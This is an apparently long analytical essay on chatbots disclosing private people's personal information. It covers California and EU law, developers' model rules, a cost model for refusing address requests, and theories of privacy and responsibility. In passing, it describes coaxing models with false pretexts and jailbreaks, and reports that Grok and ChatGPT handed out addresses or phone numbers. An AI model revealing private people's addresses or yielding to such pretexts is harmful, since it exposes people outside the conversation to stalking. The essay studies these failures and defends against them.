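When Hamburg published its paper, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) raised the possibility that American and European law would diverge. A month later, California took the opposite position from Hamburg. Its law AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's main privacy act to clarify that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information".

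California's wording is simpler than the Board's test because it refers to what the system can output and doesn't mention the means people are reasonably likely to use. A single successful jailbreak could therefore be enough to show that a model contains personal information.

The same act excludes most of what a chatbot is likely to have learned from the web, because its definition of personal information leaves out publicly available information. This includes government records and anything a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. It also includes information she gave to someone who then made it available, unless she had restricted it to a specific audience. If a woman gives a friend her number without any restriction and the friend posts it online, the act may no longer protect it.

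When AB 1008 took effect, the act's right to deletion also covered only information that a business had collected from the person making the request. A developer that copied her address from a website had not collected it from her. So California law recognises that a model can contain her address, but may give her no right to have it removed.

European law has no general exemption of this kind. The Board treats public availability as one factor in whether people could reasonably expect a developer to use their data. Another is whether they know the data is online.

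| Question | EDPB | Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model contain personal data? | Yes, depending on the model | No | Yes, if it can output the data |
| Does public information count as personal data? | Yes | Yes, in inputs and outputs | Mostly no |
| What can the person exposed ask a developer to erase? | Data in the model and its output, if a legal ground applies | Data in inputs and outputs only | Data that the developer collected from her |

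The American approach gives more weight to free expression. California's exemption avoids the risk that officials and companies could hide misconduct by having true public facts erased. But the exemption depends on where information came from, so it treats a woman's home address in a property register like a senator's voting record. It therefore does a poor job of protecting practical obscurity, the privacy people have when public records about them are hard to find, which the US Supreme Court has recognised in cases about government files.

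### Can the user be liable?

All these rules are aimed mainly at companies. A user who coaxes a chatbot into revealing someone's address may also break the law, though there seem to be no reported cases of a court punishing anyone for the coaxing itself.

The GDPR exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes. Someone who asks for a neighbour's number to return a parcel is probably exempt. But the Court of Justice held in 2003 that the exemption doesn't cover publishing people's details on a website open to everyone. An employer or private detective can't rely on it either. A user who isn't exempt may become a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and would then need a legal basis. IAPP's *Do LLMs store personal data?* mentions that lawyers have debated whether ordinary users are controllers of what they type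 and what the chatbot returns.

Computer crime laws might apply to jailbreaks. Section 202a of Germany's criminal code makes it a crime to get around a security measure to reach data not intended for you. The Hamburg Commissioner cites it in arguing that deliberately defeating a model's safeguards might be illegal. A prosecutor would have to show that a refusal or filter is the kind of protection the law covers. That seems arguable when someone uses an elaborate jailbreak, but far-fetched when a user simply asks again.

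Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the company that controls it. The offence covers people who trick a company's staff into revealing a customer's details, and lying to a chatbot looks similar. But a user could argue that the company consented by offering a chatbot that gave out the data. The act also provides defences, including one for journalism in the public interest.

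Doxxing laws depend more on what the user intends and does with the information. They also differ in whether they cover someone who obtains an address but never publishes it:

| Law | What it covers | Would it cover a user who keeps the address to himself? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, article 285d of the criminal code | Obtaining or sharing identifying details in order to frighten, seriously harass or hinder someone in their work | Yes, if he has that intent |
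| Germany, section 126a of the criminal code | Disseminating personal data in a way that is meant to put someone at risk of certain crimes | No |
| California, section 653.2 of the penal code | Distributing personal details electronically so that others will harass or harm someone who has reason to fear for their safety | No |

The Dutch law, in force since January 2024, fits coaxing best because it can apply before anything happens to the victim. Intent is hard to prove at that stage, although a chatbot's records may help if the user told it why he wanted the address.

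Elsewhere, the law may not apply to someone who obtains a person's information until he acts against that person. In California, a man who coaxes a woman's address out of a chatbot, drives past her house once and never tells anyone may have committed no crime, even though she has good reason to be afraid.

Making coaxing a crime would close that gap but could harm the people it is supposed to protect. Researchers who test chatbots use many of the same techniques as stalkers, and the Board's test depends on someone trying them. A broad offence would also help developers argue that a model is anonymous, because illegal methods may not count as means that people are reasonably likely to use. A law that requires intent to frighten or harass, as the Dutch one does, largely avoids both problems.

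## Developers' rules on personal information

Most of these laws apply only after a chatbot has given out someone's address. Whether it gives out the address depends on its developer's rules. Some rules, such as terms of service, bind users, who can lose their accounts for breaking them. Others set out how the model should answer. Rules for the model matter more to the person whose address could be revealed, because terms of service are unlikely to deter a stalker.

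### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 edition tells models to decline when a user asks for private or sensitive facts about someone, "even if the information is available somewhere online" (OpenAI, 2025). So a model shouldn't give out a home address just because a data broker has posted it. Whether information counts as private depends partly on context, and models may share facts about public figures that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

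This rule is at the root level, the highest of five, so neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override it. A firm that delivers court papers, for example, couldn't switch it off for its staff.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a mistake. The user then says he meant her personal mobile number, which is the sort of follow-up that coaxing often starts with. The model should decline to give that number whatever his reason, but offer the office details again or ask why he wants to reach her so that it can suggest an official channel.

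In another example, a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the model should list some with their contact details. Some of the phone numbers may be the agents' own mobiles, but the agents advertise them to get customers. The model therefore has to work out why a number is online as well as whether it is online. The reason is easy to work out for an estate agent's advertisement but harder for an old PDF like the one that apparently contained Novak's number.

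The rule is much looser about information that users supply. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should make one. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, so rearranging it adds little risk. It also reasons that many other tools could do the same job. The model is not allowed to add private details that weren't in the file.

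That reasoning works for an alumni association updating its records. It is weaker if somebody has stolen the directory, since a spreadsheet is easier to search and combine with other lists. OpenAI tells the model to assume the user has the right to share the file, and relies on its terms of service and monitoring to deal with misuse.

The Model Spec also lists a few "red-line principles" that apply to every use of OpenAI's models. One commits the company to protecting people's privacy "in their interactions with AI". Read literally, that covers the user but not a third party whose information is revealed, because they aren't interacting with the AI. The third party has to rely on the root-level rule, or on a separate red line against mass surveillance if someone is collecting information about many people.

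### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no changes to the privacy rule in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the rules around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), another value is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Those people could include someone outside the conversation.

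Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in substance. However, when OpenAI explains what root-level rules are for, it now gives more prominence to the exposure of private personal information and less to physical harm. Mowshowitz calls this a bad change. The two concerns overlap for home addresses, since the worst result of exposing one is that someone goes there to harm the resident.

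Another addition prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating work or acting indirectly. This might help when agents split the profiling of a stranger into small tasks, but only if the model assigning the tasks detects that together they would profile someone.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The same is true of some of the older privacy examples. In one, a user asks for the home addresses, Social Security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company called Acme, supposedly to discuss a business partnership. Hardly anyone would think a chatbot should provide them. A request for one private person's address from someone with a plausible reason would be a harder test, but the October 2025 edition contains no such example.

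### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than OpenAI does. Its constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the things Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm. Claude should also weigh harm to people outside the conversation. But the constitution has no flat ban on giving out private information like OpenAI's. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's general approach as based on rules of action and Anthropic's as emphasising character and virtue.

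A fixed rule is more predictable, and a user can't argue a model out of it if the model follows it. Judgement can handle cases that nobody foresaw but gives a manipulative user more to argue with. The little evidence from outside tests doesn't favour either approach. Claude refused Novak's pretexts, while ChatGPT gave out his number at the first request despite the rule.

Anthropic also has a usage policy, which binds users. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes the policy's ban on violating privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws", for example by sharing personal information without consent. In countries where selling home addresses is legal, the reference to the law makes this ban narrower than OpenAI's rule. The policy also forbids collecting private information, including non-public contact details, without permission. A user could argue that an address on a data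 broker's website is public, but OpenAI's wording rules out that argument.

Anthropic acknowledges that its training data will incidentally contain some personal information, although the company doesn't seek out information about particular individuals. Whether that information appears in an answer depends on Claude's training and any filters, not on the usage policy.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI forbids users to violate other people's privacy or to track or monitor them without consent. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. For the models themselves, Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists revealing personal information that can lead to harm among the outputs Google tries to prevent, and gives Social Security numbers as the example. It doesn't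 mention home addresses there, though revealing them can also lead to harm.

xAI's terms forbid users to violate a person's privacy. This is the rule that was in place when Grok gave Futurism's reporters ten current home addresses. It puts the duty on the user, who may be the person with a motive to break it.

| Developer | Do people outside the conversation count? | Is there a separate rule for public figures? | Can a stated purpose change the answer? |
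|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, models must withhold their private information | Yes, models may share facts that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm | A harmful purpose can lead to refusal, but a good one doesn't unlock private information |
| Anthropic | Yes, Claude should weigh their privacy and any harm to them | No | Yes, in either direction |
| Google | Yes, users must respect their privacy, and models should not reveal harmful personal information | No | Possibly, through the exceptions |
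| xAI | Yes, users must respect their privacy | No | The terms give no exception |

### A purpose that nobody can check

A process server, who delivers court papers, might ask a chatbot for a woman's home address. A journalist, a cousin who lost touch with her years ago, or a former partner who wants to frighten her might ask in the same words. If the chatbot asks why, the former partner can say he is a process server.

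The wording of a request sometimes reveals something about its purpose. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* gives an example from the constitution. If a user asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, Claude should assume he wants to avoid an accident. If he asks how to make the gas, Claude should be more hesitant. Requests for an address rarely differ in this way, because a cousin and a former partner want the same fact.

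For messages like these, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might send them and choose the best response overall. Under the constitution, some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one user in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the answer.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 users each ask for the home address of a different woman, none of them a public figure. Ten users want to harm or frighten the woman they name. The other 990 have honest reasons, and if refused they would each lose an hour on average, either finding the address some other way or doing without it. Half of the ten hostile users would have found the address anyway, so answering everyone exposes five women who would otherwise have been safe.

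Refusing everyone costs honest users 990 hours. It is therefore the better policy if the harm to each of the five women is worse than losing 990/5 = 198 hours, or about five working weeks. More generally, refusing is better when

s · d · H > (1 − s) · c

Here s is the share of users who are hostile, d is the share of hostile users who couldn't get the address elsewhere, H is the average harm to each woman they reach as a result, and c is the average loss to an honest user from a refusal. H and c must be in the same unit, which is hours in this example.

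Having to move house could easily take a woman more than 198 hours, even if the hostile user never touches her. But the result depends heavily on s, the share of users who are hostile, which nobody has measured. If only one user in 10,000 were hostile, the harm would have to exceed about 20,000 hours, or ten working years, for refusing to be better. A violent assault might do that much harm, but a few unwanted letters would not. Some refusals can also do far more harm than the average, such as refusing a survivor who is trying to find out whether her abuser has moved to her town.

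The formula also helps explain why OpenAI treats the mayor's office number differently from her mobile. A hostile caller to the office reaches her staff, so H is small, while many residents have ordinary reasons to call.

Suppose the chatbot gives the address only to users who say they are process servers. Twenty of the 990 honest users are process servers and say so. If all ten hostile users learn about the rule and make the same claim, the chatbot gives out 30 addresses. A third of them go to hostile users, compared with 1% if it had answered everyone. It still exposes the same five women, but saves honest users 20 hours instead of 990.

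The share of hostile users among those who make the claim is

s · f / (s · f + (1 − s) · g)

where f is the share of hostile users who make it and g is the share of honest users who do. The claim is reassuring only if f is smaller than g. Process servers are rare, so g is only about 2% here. Even if just one of the ten hostile users lied, about 5% of the people claiming to be process servers would be hostile, which is still five times the share among all users.

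A stated bad purpose is much better evidence than a stated good one, because an honest user has little reason to invent a bad purpose. This supports the asymmetry in OpenAI's rules. OpenAI tells models to refuse when a user reveals an illegal aim, even if they would have given the same information to someone else. It also tells them never to question users about their intentions just to decide whether to refuse, and it recognises no "good cause" exception for sensitive personal data, even for research.

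The Model Spec makes the same point about pretence with an example in which a man says he plans to vote for a certain candidate and asks the model to change his mind with arguments aimed at someone like him. OpenAI wants the model to offer only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could get personalised propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The same reasoning applies to a woman who asks a chatbot for her own address. She may only want to know what strangers could find out, but a stalker can claim to be her. But refusing her makes it harder for her to discover that she needs to ask for erasure.

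Some honest users don't need the address. A charity that traces missing relatives can find the woman and ask whether she wants to hear from her cousin, and a journalist can often contact her through her employer. The process server is harder to help, because someone avoiding court papers won't agree to receive them. A service that checked his identity and kept a record of his searches could give him the address with less risk. It would have to do this outside an ordinary conversation, and using an OpenAI model to supply the address would break the root-level rule.

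### What system cards report

Developers' written rules protect people only if the models follow them. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The evaluation covered more than 100 kinds of behaviour, so this figure doesn't show how well the models protect other people's privacy.

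Developers could publish that information in system cards, the reports on safety tests that often accompany new models. OpenAI comes closest to doing this. Its 2025 card for GPT-5 gives a separate score for requests for personal data, and its card for o3 and o4-mini gives separate results for requests to name people in photographs, where adversarial requests sometimes got past the models' refusals.

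Other developers' cards contain less about privacy. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 gives an overall rate of harmless answers to requests that break the company's usage policy, but no separate rate for requests about private individuals. xAI's 2025 card for Grok 4 covers refusals in general, deception and dangerous scientific knowledge, but has no privacy test. Google reports overall changes in how often Gemini 2.5 breaks the company's safety rules. It also looked for personal information in text that the models had memorised and found none. This is encouraging, but it applies only to memorised training data, not to what Gemini might reveal after searching the web.

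A model can fail completely on privacy and still get a high overall score. If 2% of the requests in a test concern private people, a model that answers all of them can still score 98%.

Even a separate privacy score could mislead if it rewarded every refusal. A model that refused to give out any phone number would get full marks, even though it would also withhold the numbers of the mayor's office and estate agents, which OpenAI counts as a mistake. A better test would score responses to requests for both private and public details. It would also repeat the private requests with a polite follow-up and a false pretext, with web search switched on, because a model that refuses at first may comply when asked again.

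## Moral accounts of the wrong and who is responsible

Developers' rules treat giving out a private person's phone number as wrong, but developers explain little about why. The reason matters in cases that the rules don't settle, such as when nobody misuses the number or when its owner once posted it online herself. Some philosophers and legal scholars think the wrong is her loss of control over the information. Others think it lies in breaking the norms under which she shared the information, in particular ways of handling it, or in the resulting harm.

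Three cases help to compare these views. A chatbot gives a stranger a woman's phone number that it memorised in training. An agent uses public web pages to identify the woman who writes a pseudonymous blog. An email assistant forwards its owner's colleague a message in which a friend of the owner describes her divorce. In each case, the recipient does nothing with the information and the woman never finds out.

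### Control and consent

The legal philosopher Charles Fried defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". Nobody can control everything others know about them, so Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, adopt the philosopher Andrei Marmor's more modest view that people have an interest in a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others. The friend going through a divorce used that control when she chose whom to tell, and the assistant took it away, whether or not she ever finds out.

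The phone number and the blog are harder cases, because the women may have put the underlying facts online themselves. In a 1975 article, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that someone who owns a picture and has a right that others not look at it waives that right by inviting people to look, or by absent-mindedly leaving the picture where others would have trouble avoiding it. By this reasoning, a woman who leaves her phone number on a public page has no complaint when a chatbot repeats it.

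Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right by accident. A driver who leaves the keys in his car hasn't given the car away, and someone who receives a misaddressed email shouldn't read it. They extend the point to facts that others infer. In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched an app that scanned public tweets and alerted followers when the writer seemed to be struggling. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but after protests it withdrew the app within nine days. Rumbold and Wilson think Samaritans misread what people had agreed to by tweeting.

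On Rumbold and Wilson's view, unmasking the blogger wrongs her, since she published her posts but plainly not her name. Whether revealing the phone number is wrong depends on how it got online. Its owner waived no privacy right if a data broker posted it, but apparently did if she posted it on purpose. The person whose contact details GPT-2 reproduced apparently waived that right too, although Carlini and colleagues counted that case as a breach of privacy. Rumbold and Wilson could answer that the waiver was limited, because they allow people to release others from some obligations and not the rest.

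Control theorists must also say whether a woman loses privacy when a model could give out her number but never does. Menges defends the control account against objections of this kind by proposing a different idea of control. On his view, her privacy depends on whether she is the right kind of source of any flow of information that actually happens.

A more practical worry is that if people had complete control over information about themselves, nobody could mention a brother's illness to a friend without permission. Marmor includes the word "reasonable" to prevent this, but Rumbold and Wilson still accept a demanding result. If you know that your sister is hiding the loss of her job, you infringe her right by piecing it together from her behaviour and telling others. They excuse only people who can't help noticing.

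Someone who asks a chatbot how to support a sister who has lost her job also reveals the job loss. Forbidding the question would be absurd, and someone who defines privacy as control over personal information can say that the sister still has reasonable control. But judging what is reasonable is hard without considering who is talking to whom and why, and contextual integrity addresses those questions.

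### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2010) argues in *Privacy in Context* that the right to privacy is a right to have personal information flow according to the norms of its setting, not a right to control it or restrict access to it. These norms cover the people involved, the type of information and the conditions for passing it on. All three cases seem to breach such norms, whatever the recipient does next.

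Nissenbaum treats a breach as only presumptively wrong, then weighs the interests of everyone affected, broader ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In medicine, patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. People will likewise confide less in friends whose assistants pass on their emails. A single leak that nobody discovers has no such effect, so this argument is a stronger objection to building assistants that leak than to one forwarded message.

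The purposes of a setting can also favor disclosing information that the person concerned wants withheld. Nissenbaum accepts, for example, that health data may sometimes go to public health officials against a patient's wishes, to contain a disease.

The blogger's case raises the question of which norms apply to an inferred fact. Nissenbaum disputes companies' common assumption that if they may hold raw data, they may also use whatever they derive from it. Her best-known counterexample is the American retailer Target, which used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. The norms for information about vitamins and toiletries don't automatically apply to information about pregnancy. Nissenbaum suggests that shopping data might instead be subject to stricter rules because of what it can reveal. Similarly, the fact that anyone may read a blog doesn't settle whether anyone may learn who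 writes it.

The theory presumes in favour of established norms, so it can be criticised as conservative. Nissenbaum defends the presumption on the grounds that such norms often embody a settled compromise between competing interests. She concedes that critics may call this naive, since norms can also survive because they suit the powerful. A custom that lets a husband read his wife's messages, for example, could be old and still be unjust. She replies that people can identify bad norms as well as bad innovations by weighing interests and values. That seems adequate in principle, but the outcome then depends heavily on who does the weighing.

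An analyst applying contextual integrity to a new technology usually looks for an older setting that resembles it. Scholars have compared search engines to public libraries, for example. A chatbot resembles a librarian, a telephone operator, a private detective and a friend who can't keep a secret, and the norms for these differ. A telephone operator, for instance, gives out listed numbers to anyone who asks. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis argues that if courts adopt the theory, companies will usually get the comparison that suits them, because they have more money and courtroom experience. Nissenbaum had already written in 2019 that a new technology can be evaluated without an older counterpart, though the evaluation then relies even more on the judge's values. Diamantis proposes no replacement for the theory and allows that the alternatives may be worse.

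Researchers who test language models avoid some of this uncertainty by fixing the norms in advance. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) says these researchers take norms from legal codes, surveys or their own judgement. But laws don't always match what people consider right, and a survey of individual preferences can miss the collective side of privacy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu make a similar complaint in their position paper, and also warn that a model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt or the order of the options.

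This affects how to read the leak rates of email assistants. Cheong and colleagues' rate, for example, measures how often assistants broke the rule they chose, which put every optional form field off limits. A test does need some fixed rule to produce a score, and the choice of rule makes little difference for a clear breach, such as forwarding a friend's account of her divorce.

### Solove's taxonomy

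*A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2006) sorts the activities that cause privacy problems into four groups: collecting information, processing it, disseminating it, and invading people's lives. Daniel Solove, a legal scholar, had given up looking for one thing that all privacy violations have in common. The forwarded email is a breach of confidentiality, which means breaking a promise, often an unspoken one, to keep something private. The other two cases fall under categories that apply even when every fact was public.

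One of these is increased accessibility. A woman's number may have been on a web page for years, but a chatbot makes it easier for a stranger to get. This harms her by reducing her practical obscurity, even though it reveals no secret. The other is aggregation, which is how the agent unmasked the blogger. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) cites a 1951 demonstration that reproduced most of a classified order of battle (a list of a military's units and how they are organised) from public sources alone. Public facts about a person can likewise be combined to reveal a secret.

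The categories are better for identifying what happened than for judging whether it was wrong. A biographer aggregates facts and a search engine makes them more accessible, but neither activity is necessarily wrong. In *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, María Angel and Ryan Calo object to giving up on a definition of privacy, because without one it is hard to explain why a problem belongs on the list. Solove (2026) replies that a taxonomy is more inclusive and flexible than a search for privacy's essence, and can evolve. That helps with chatbots, which raise problems that nobody had in mind in 2006. But deciding whether the agent wronged the blogger still requires weighing her interests against the user's reasons.

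Brookings' *Databuse* is sceptical that combining public facts can violate privacy. It argues that people knowingly gave most of this material to others in return for some benefit, often understanding that somebody would analyse it. That may be true of a shopper with a loyalty card, but it isn't true of a homeowner whose address is in a property register, or of the student in Chen and colleagues' study whose university kept publishing her photograph and name over her objections.

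### Harm

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. His principle limits laws and punishments, so an act can be wrong even if society should not forbid it. Mill also saw that the same words can be harmless or dangerous depending on the setting. He thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish a man for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Similarly, a home address does little damage in a property register but may do a great deal if a furious former partner gets it.

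The philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm, in the sense relevant to law, as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2021) applies this idea to privacy, and its list of harms includes physical injury, lost money and distress, as well as damage to relationships and loss of autonomy. Such lists come largely from American court cases, and *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) points to research showing that people often experience privacy harms differently.

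A harm-based view struggles to explain what is wrong with a disclosure that nobody notices or uses. The woman with the memorised number may get no call, the blogger may keep her job, and the colleague may forget about the divorce. If harm means injury or distress, nobody in these cases has suffered any.

One reply is that exposing someone to a risk is wrong even if no harm follows. This works well for the phone number, which could have gone to anyone, but less well for the email, since one discreet colleague poses little danger. Another reply comes from Feinberg, who held that people can be harmed without knowing it, as when someone ruins a man's reputation among people whose opinion he values and he never hears of it. If the friend has an interest in deciding who knows about her divorce, the assistant has set back that interest. But that interest is very close to control, so this reply defends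 the harm-based view by relying on an idea from the rival control-based view.

Citron and Solove argue that courts shouldn't require proof of harm when it is irrelevant to a lawsuit's purpose, such as deterring careless companies.

| Account | Memorised number | Inferred identity | Forwarded email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, as Rumbold and Wilson understand it | Wrong, unless she meant to make the number public | Wrong, because she didn't mean to reveal her name | Wrong, if she wrote in confidence |
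| Contextual integrity | Presumed wrong outside the setting in which she shared it | Presumed wrong, even if every clue was public | Presumed wrong |
| Solove's taxonomy | Increased accessibility | Aggregation and identification | Breach of confidentiality |
| Harm, if it means injury or distress | A risk, but no harm | A risk, but no harm | Little risk and no harm |

The table assumes that nothing bad follows. If a stranger starts calling the woman at night, all four accounts support her complaint. They differ most over acts with no visible victim, and chatbots may produce a great many of these.

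### Is it wrong to infer a secret from public facts?

The blogger's case divides philosophers more than the other two. Rumbold and Wilson imagine Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs for research. She doesn't realise that experts can use it to detect a rare genetic disorder she has kept secret. A researcher called Brian discovers the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates her right to privacy, and that he would probably infringe it merely by trying to find out.

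Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view. His Inference Principle holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. If Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, Tom may infer that Smith's kidneys have failed, even if Smith didn't know that dialysis implies this. Each step is innocent, so Mainz finds it hard to see where a violation could occur. He also relies on Thomson's claim that nobody violates a right simply by knowing something.

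Mainz argues that the alternative is absurdly demanding. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck nearly always vote Republican, and that his new neighbour Jones keeps his politics private. If Tim can't help inferring Jones's politics once he knows what Jones drives, Rumbold and Wilson seem committed to saying that Tim should look away when Jones parks, or cover his ears when Jones talks about the truck.

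This is a good objection to a duty not to notice things, but it has less force when someone deliberately sets an agent to work. The user who unmasks the blogger has to give the agent a task and wait while it searches, and he can tell from her pseudonym that she wants to keep her name private. Mainz mentions the philosopher Lauritz Munch, who sees no moral difference in principle between learning a fact with an X-ray device and learning it by statistical inference. Mainz thinks there is a difference when the starting information was legitimate. But a long, deliberate search seems closer to using an X-ray device than to the case of the neighbour's truck.

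The Inference Principle also covers less of what chatbots do than it may seem to. It applies only if the user obtained every underlying fact legitimately, and Mainz concedes that companies may have acquired much of their personal information illegitimately. He suggests that getting the facts by deceiving Smith would also be illegitimate. A user who lies to a chatbot deceives a different party, but the lie still gets around a safeguard meant to protect the person exposed. Mainz also accepts that using an inference can be wrong even when making it isn't. So the two sides disagree mainly about a user who unmasks the blogger from legitimate sources, tells nobody and does nothing with the information.

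### The user's choice and the developer's share

A developer might argue that when a user coaxes out an address and harasses the woman who lives there, the user is solely responsible. The developer could cite *Causation in the Law* (1959), in which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people usually trace harm back only as far as the last free and deliberate act intended to cause it, which is why they blame an arsonist but not the shop that sold him matches.

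The argument fails when the earlier party's job was to guard against that very act. In a 1948 English case, a decorator alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked. A thief walked in and took the client's jewellery. The court held the decorator liable because the point of locking a door is to keep out people who choose to steal. A chatbot likewise withholds addresses because some of the people who ask mean harm, so a developer can't cite one person's harmful choice as a complete excuse.

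Developers can also foresee misuse in general even though they can't predict it in a particular conversation. Suppose that one request in 10,000 for a private address comes from someone who means harm, and that a chatbot answers 100,000 such requests. If the requests are independent, the chance that none of the answers goes to such a person is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹⁰

or about one in 22,000. A friend who gives out one address can honestly say that he didn't expect trouble. A company that answers at this scale can't.

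How much blame a developer deserves depends on what it could reasonably have prevented. xAI could have trained Grok to refuse requests for private home addresses, as its competitors had done with their chatbots. A developer has a much better defence if its chatbot reveals private information only under an elaborate new jailbreak. That defence weakens once somebody reports the flaw. For example, if OpenAI had left the flaw in place after learning of the attack that extracted memorised text from ChatGPT, it would have done so by choice.

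A developer's profit matters more to who should pay for precautions than to who is to blame. A phone company earns money from stalkers' calls, but few people would say it wrongs the victims by charging for those calls. A chatbot's readiness to answer questions helps the developer sell it, but also puts strangers at risk. Those strangers get nothing in return, so it is fair to expect the developer to pay for testing, complaint handling and perhaps compensation.

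Whether the developer is complicit in the harassment depends on what complicity requires. If it requires sharing the wrongdoer's aim, hardly any developer is complicit. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) defends a broader view, on which knowingly contributing to a wrong can be enough, and the degree of blame depends partly on how important the contribution was. On that view, a developer that knows its chatbot gives out private addresses and doesn't fix it is complicit to some extent. It is only slightly complicit if the user could have found the address elsewhere in a minute, and more so if only the chatbot could have supplied it.

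None of this reduces the user's blame. One party's responsibility doesn't lessen another's, so a stalker who had help is as guilty as one who worked alone.

The user of an email assistant may be careless rather than malicious. When he connects his mailbox, he decides on behalf of everyone who has written to him that the assistant can read their messages. He can't be expected to audit the model, but he can keep a folder of confidential messages out of its reach or limit who can give it instructions. If the product doesn't let him do either, whoever designed it bears more of the responsibility.

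### Publishers of the original information

Often somebody else put the information online first. A data broker that sells searchable home addresses has the least excuse, because its business is making people easy to find and it can foresee that some customers will intend harm. A government agency that publishes an unredacted document has been careless, but before language models became common it could hardly have foreseen that a chatbot would find a phone number deep inside an old PDF and provide it on request.

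Publishers can now foresee uses of their pages that they once could not. A university that posts staff members' mobile numbers today should expect agents to read the page, and it can remove the numbers with almost no effort. The developer still has its own duty, because its model may already have memorised them.

Some people would also blame the woman for putting her number online. Rumbold and Wilson consider the same objection in the case of Annabel, who might have guessed that a genetic code would reveal a genetic disorder. They answer that people don't forfeit a right by being naive. Naivety may be a reason to give people better warnings, but it doesn't give the user or the developer permission.

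### Disclosure in the public interest

Exposing a person is sometimes justified. Suppose a pseudonymous account praises a new drug, and a reporter uses an agent to discover that the account belongs to the official who approved the drug. The official loses control of a fact she wanted to hide, but the public has a strong claim to know it. Under contextual integrity, the purposes of public office support that claim. Nissenbaum notes that voters expect to know how their representatives vote, although they keep their own votes secret. The official may lose her job as a result, which is a setback, but on Feinberg's definition the exposure harms her only if it also wrongs her.

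This justifies revealing the link between the account and her office, but not revealing her home address or her children's names, from which the public would learn nothing about the drug.

The reporter also has to identify the right person. Agents sometimes name the wrong one, as one did in Lermen and colleagues' test, so the reporter should treat an agent's answer only as a lead and confirm it with documents or by asking the official.

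This doesn't mean a chatbot should unmask people for anyone who claims a public interest. The official could use the same agent to find the colleague who tipped off the reporter. A newspaper should check a name before publishing it and has to answer for the decision afterwards, while a chatbot gives the name privately to a user it can't identify. Refusing does make reporting harder, especially for small newsrooms without investigators. A chatbot can partly make up for this by helping with the official's public record, such as her votes, meetings and declared interests, which are the proper subject of scrutiny.

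### Testing on real people

Researchers may have to reveal someone's personal information to prove that a chatbot will disclose it. Arguing that the information was already public is a bad defence. In 2016 Danish researchers released data on tens of thousands of users of the dating site OkCupid. When someone asked the lead researcher whether they had anonymised it, he replied, "No. Data is already public", according to Constellation Research's *If Your Data Is Already 'Public'*. People who answer intimate questions to find a partner have not agreed to appear in a downloadable file, and releasing one makes their answers more accessible in the way Solove describes.

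Many tests don't need real people. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models single common words as secrets to study how they leak what they are told to hide. *Agents of Chaos* invented an owner for one of its agents, and the agent's failure to protect him was as informative as if he had been real. When a test does need real people, the next best option is to get their consent, as Chen and colleagues did with the academics they profiled and Carlini and colleagues did with the person whose details GPT-2 had reproduced.

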